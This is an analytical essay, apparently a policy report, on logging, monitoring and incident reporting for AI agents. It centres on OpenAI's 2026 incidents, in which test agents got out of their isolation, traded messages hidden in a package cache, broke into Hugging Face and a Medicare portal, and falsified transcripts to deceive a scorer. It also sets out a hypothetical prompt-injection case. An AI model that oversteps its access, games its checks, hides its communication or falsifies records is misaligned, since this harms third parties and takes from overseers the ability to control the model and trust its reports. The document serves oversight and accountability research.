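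The logs may also be hard to use. The agencies point out that agents produce very large, repetitive logs, and that a tool may work outside the part of the system that the company monitors. Even with perfect records, Marta's employer would need the platform's permission to read its log, the same difficulty the Tesla plaintiffs faced.

If a faulty agent sends the hotel 40 reservations that nobody wants, the hotel needs a way to report this to whoever runs the agent. The agencies want organisations to assign responsibility for errors and to involve their own staff in approving and interrupting an agent's work, but they don't describe a channel for outsiders to report problems. Including a contact address in the agent's identity would be an easy first step.

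### Harm within the permissions

At 10:04 the checking software blocked the agent from emailing Marta's diary. The hidden text could instead have contained an instruction to search the hotel's website for "room near Praterstrasse, guest meets Brandt about the merger at 2 pm". The agent is permitted to read the diary and search the website, so the software would have allowed both calls. The hotel's server would then have recorded the search, disclosing the merger to the hotel.

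One possible answer, which Booth and colleagues list among their areas of interest, is to track where data comes from as it moves through the agent. The software would mark text from the diary as internal and refuse to put it into a request to an outside website. But the dates of the trip also come from the diary, and the hotel needs them. Somebody has to decide which internal facts may be sent out for which purpose, and an agent that handles many kinds of task will need many such decisions. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues also ask what happens when an agent combines harmless pieces of data into something more sensitive than any of them, and whether the user who receives the result is allowed to see it.

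An agent can cause harm within its permissions without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a server's uptime, which may disable security updates because they require a restart. Its permissions allow the change and its log records it accurately, but the server is left exposed. A rule against disabling updates would prevent this case, but someone has to think of the rule first. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern and pausing it when the two diverge. This can catch cases that nobody listed, but it also produces false alarms.

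None of these documents reports a test of how much its recommendations reduce harm. The agencies invented their scenarios, and they say that current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and should value reversibility above efficiency. Following that advice, the company would have Marta's agent reserve a refundable room rather than the cheaper non-refundable one.

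Permissions also work only if the agent can't get around the software that enforces them, and in 2026 some of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments.

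## OpenAI's agents in 2026 and who read their logs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed two systems without permission, first a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and then the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had an almost complete record of what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack, but didn't notice the attack until it had ended. Reading records takes separate work from making them, and Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires only that events be recorded.

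### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on the portal that were not meant for the public. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

An event like this normally leaves two records. The developer has the agent's transcript, which lists the agent's commands, their results and often the model's written reasoning about its next step. The website's operator has a server log, which lists each request for a file with its time and the network address it came from. The transcript can show which agent opened the file, what task it was working on and what it did with the contents. The server log shows that something fetched the file, but a request from an AI agent can look like one from any other program. Even if the portal's staff had spotted an odd download in July, they might not have been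 able to trace it to OpenAI.

The delay between June and August was at least a month. If OpenAI kept the transcript, the delay was in reading it. A developer can shorten such a delay by having software check each transcript while the agent is still working.

The delay between August and September was different, because by then OpenAI knew and the government didn't. Some of it may have been reasonable, since a company should check that it has read a log correctly before it tells a government that its files are exposed. But a first notice needs only the date, the portal and the names of the files, and the company can correct it later. Until the notice arrives, the portal's operator has no reason to check how the files became reachable or whether anyone else opened them.

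Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. If the files contained such information, the government body that held them was the first to have this duty, but it couldn't report the breach while unaware of it. It is less clear whether the duty also applies to a foreign developer whose transcripts now contain copies of the files.

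### Eleven days in July

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best account of the second incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face using exposed credentials and flaws in its software.

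| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The agents' main message board starts |
| 10 July | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials on the board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents turn to the attack and get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the message board |
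| 29 July | The outside investigators begin work at OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives the date when OpenAI detected the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that the company did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face, which had no access to the transcripts, shut the agents out six days before OpenAI noticed anything.

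The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, an average of over 500 an hour. Nobody could have read them all, but a small sample would very likely have revealed the attack. About 60% of the traffic on the afternoon of 11 July concerned it. If someone at OpenAI had picked five items at random from that afternoon, there would have been about a 99% chance that at least one mentioned the attack.

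That person would first have had to know that the messages existed. The agents wrote them as folder names in the cache of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for other programs to install. About 1.2 million of the cache's roughly 20 million entries were messages or fragments of files. The cache recorded everything the agents told each other there, but OpenAI had not set it up as a log, and an administrator would have had little reason to open it.

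The transcripts were logs, and much easier to search than most. The reasoning text in one includes the sentence "We've found other agents!" Software that looked for such passages as they appeared could have raised an alarm on the first evening, but it would also have raised false alarms. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the software wrongly flagged one run in 200, then 30,000 runs would produce 150 false alarms, which a few people could check in a day. If it wrongly flagged one in ten, there would be 3,000, and staff would probably stop reading them.

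### What OpenAI handed over

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit by the investigators, but it invited them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in all. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators received the 1.2 million entries from the message board and, at first, about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This sample was useful for following the attack but poor for estimating how many agents took part, because it left out most of those that didn't. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs by the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July, that contained the board's address. The two sets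 overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators then tested whether the second set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check worked because two systems had recorded the same events, as in the comparison of an office assistant's log with the file store's.

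The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which the Orange Book had required in 1985. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### What the transcripts could establish

From these records, Wijk and colleagues could determine who took part, the order of events and what the agents wrote about their reasons. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

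The transcripts indicate that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers to the test. The weakness that an agent was supposed to use was often unusable, which made the task impossible to complete as intended, and many of the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer code without it. In their reasoning text, they repeatedly worried that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong route, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

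Reasoning text of this kind is better evidence than the explanation Replit's agent gave after deleting a database, because the model wrote it before acting and the investigators could compare it with what the agent did next. It doesn't prove what caused the action, but hundreds of transcripts in which the same reason is followed by commands that fit it are hard to explain otherwise.

The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, or how the behaviour arose in training.

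### Records that the agents could alter

In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would read the transcripts, so many of them tried to falsify them. Some found a way to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and expect they missed some. All the cases they found were small trials that hid nothing important, and the steps to set up the trick were visible.

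A second record of what each machine ran, made where the agents could not interfere with it, could have exposed these entries. Signing the log would not have exposed them, because they were already false when written.

Other parts of the record were missing. When a container (the sealed environment in which an agent works) reset, the latest part of its transcript was lost, and some transcripts broke off early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over machines that ran the cache, so they could have edited or deleted messages before anyone made a copy. The investigators think this is unlikely, because they saw only failed attempts to delete messages and the agents had little reason to alter the record, but they could not rule it out.

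### Reading by machine

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). If the average was five million, the whole set would be 6.5 billion tokens, and one person reading full-time at normal speed would need about 160 years to read it.

The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. OpenAI limits how much text a customer can send to its models each minute, which restricted how many questions they could ask. The limit was 40 million tokens a minute at first, and OpenAI raised it to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. The transcripts totaled 6.5 billion tokens, so asking one question of every transcript takes about 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Twenty such questions would take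 54 hours at the first limit, longer than the two days OpenAI had originally planned for the whole visit. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

Delegating the reading to agents made the findings less certain. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to be biased toward the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

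GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they admit they might not have noticed if it had. Two partial checks would be to have another company's model read the transcripts as well and to plant transcripts with known contents.

### Who chose the questions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI added the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

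The investigation's scope excluded the matters that bear most directly on why nobody had read the logs. OpenAI has disclosed that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May and that they compromised its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report on these matters before publication and did not check its claims. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of why eleven days passed between the first message and the first suspicion.

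OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The confidential version quoted more than 100 verbatim passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them, and the investigators paraphrased the rest. The report opens with the investigators' statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, though readers can't see what was removed.

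METR took no payment apart from the computing credit, but the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgement in drafting and negotiating the text, though they stand by the conclusions. Any investigator in their position would have felt the same pressure, since OpenAI was under no obligation to let them in.

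### The access METR asks for

In July, before its staff went to OpenAI, METR had described what a fuller investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough work, it suggested removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour went away. Its 14 October 2026 proposal on independent assessors in general centres on transcripts, model checkpoints and reading capacity.

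The transcripts have to be complete, or chosen by a rule the assessor can check. The August investigation obtained such transcripts only on the third visit, and it did so because OpenAI was willing to provide them.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. With the right checkpoint, an assessor can put the same model into the same situation a hundred times and count how often it joins an attack, instead of drawing conclusions from a single episode in July. An earlier checkpoint would show whether the behaviour was already there in May. The investigators had neither checkpoint. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. That is a sensible way to handle a model that has attacked another company, but it also means that nobody can examine the most informative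 evidence.

Reading capacity covers the limit on tokens per minute and the money to pay for them. It is the least familiar of the three and the easiest to overlook in a contract. A company could hand over every transcript and truthfully claim to have withheld nothing, yet leave the assessor unable to read them all by setting the limit at 40 million tokens a minute and allowing only two days.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, explain what investigators lose as their access narrows. An investigator with the weights and training data can test a suspected cause directly. One with only logs, prompts and records of the agents' actions can reconstruct events and attribute them with some probability. One who sees only a system's inputs and outputs can reach only low-confidence conclusions, and they say this is the usual position of an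 outside regulator. The July investigators were in the middle group. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also found no standard way for a provider to hand evidence to an outsider, so investigators have to negotiate one each time. They recommend that whoever holds the weights record a hash of them, so that an assessor who gets access months later can confirm that the model is the same one.

### Why developers hold back

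Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the day after METR's proposal, gives two reasons not to make all safety information public. Some of it would help malicious people, and some, such as how much computing power a model used, is commercially sensitive. Privacy is a third reason, since logs from a public product contain customers' conversations.

All three concerns are serious. The July transcripts contain working methods for breaking into real systems. A competitor could probably learn a lot from the raw reasoning text of an unreleased model, which may be why OpenAI limited access to it. Privacy matters less for test runs, which involve no customers, but an agent that has opened a stranger's files may have copied personal details into its transcript, as could have happened with the Medicare files.

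But these are mainly reasons against publishing the material, and weaker reasons against letting an assessor read it on the company's premises under a duty of confidentiality. Anthropic accepts this and has begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. On paper, these terms are much better than those of the July investigation, in which OpenAI could remove anything non-public.

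A short list of redaction categories can still remove a lot from a report. In November METR published a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes METR's acknowledgement that the published version lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR's staff had read the evidence, which is better than having no outside reader, but everyone else has to take their conclusions on trust.

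### Who must be told, and how fast

The access described so far depended on the developers' consent. Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities, whether or not the developers consent.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | With the high-risk rules, so December 2027 at the earliest |
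| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing power), to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | January 2027 |

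Article 73 would not have covered either event, even if it had already applied. Running an agent through a hacking test is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the Medicare files were in Australia.

A separate provision, Article 55, comes closer. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. But 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market, and OpenAI could argue that the duty doesn't cover such models.

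Of the three laws, only SB 53 was in force in the summer of 2026. It defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing known about either incident comes close to meeting these three definitions.

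The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether the Hugging Face case qualifies. Agents did falsify their transcripts, and ExploitGym tests hacking skill, not honesty. OpenAI could reply that the transcripts show agents trying to fool an automatic scorer, not its staff, and that a few trial falsifications did not make a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare case fits none of the four unless the agent also deceived OpenAI about what it had done.

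New York's definition largely follows California's, so its shorter deadline would not have brought in more incidents.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. If OpenAI first knew on 19 July, a 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 3 August, 23 days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July. The deadlines therefore start sooner for a company that reads its transcripts daily, and may never start for one that doesn't read them. A legislator could close that gap by also counting from when the company should have known, as some data-protection and negligence rules do, or by requiring developers to check agents' transcripts within a set number of days.

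The reports also go to authorities, not victims, so none of the three laws would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the Australian government anything. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself if it knew that an AI model was behind it.

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have done. He spoke two and a half months after the attack, and most of what the senators could know about it came from reports that OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to publish or permit. Information about smaller events also depends mostly on what companies choose to disclose. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing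 emails secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times, so there was no harm to report under any of these laws, but somebody had found the scripts in the record within a few weeks.
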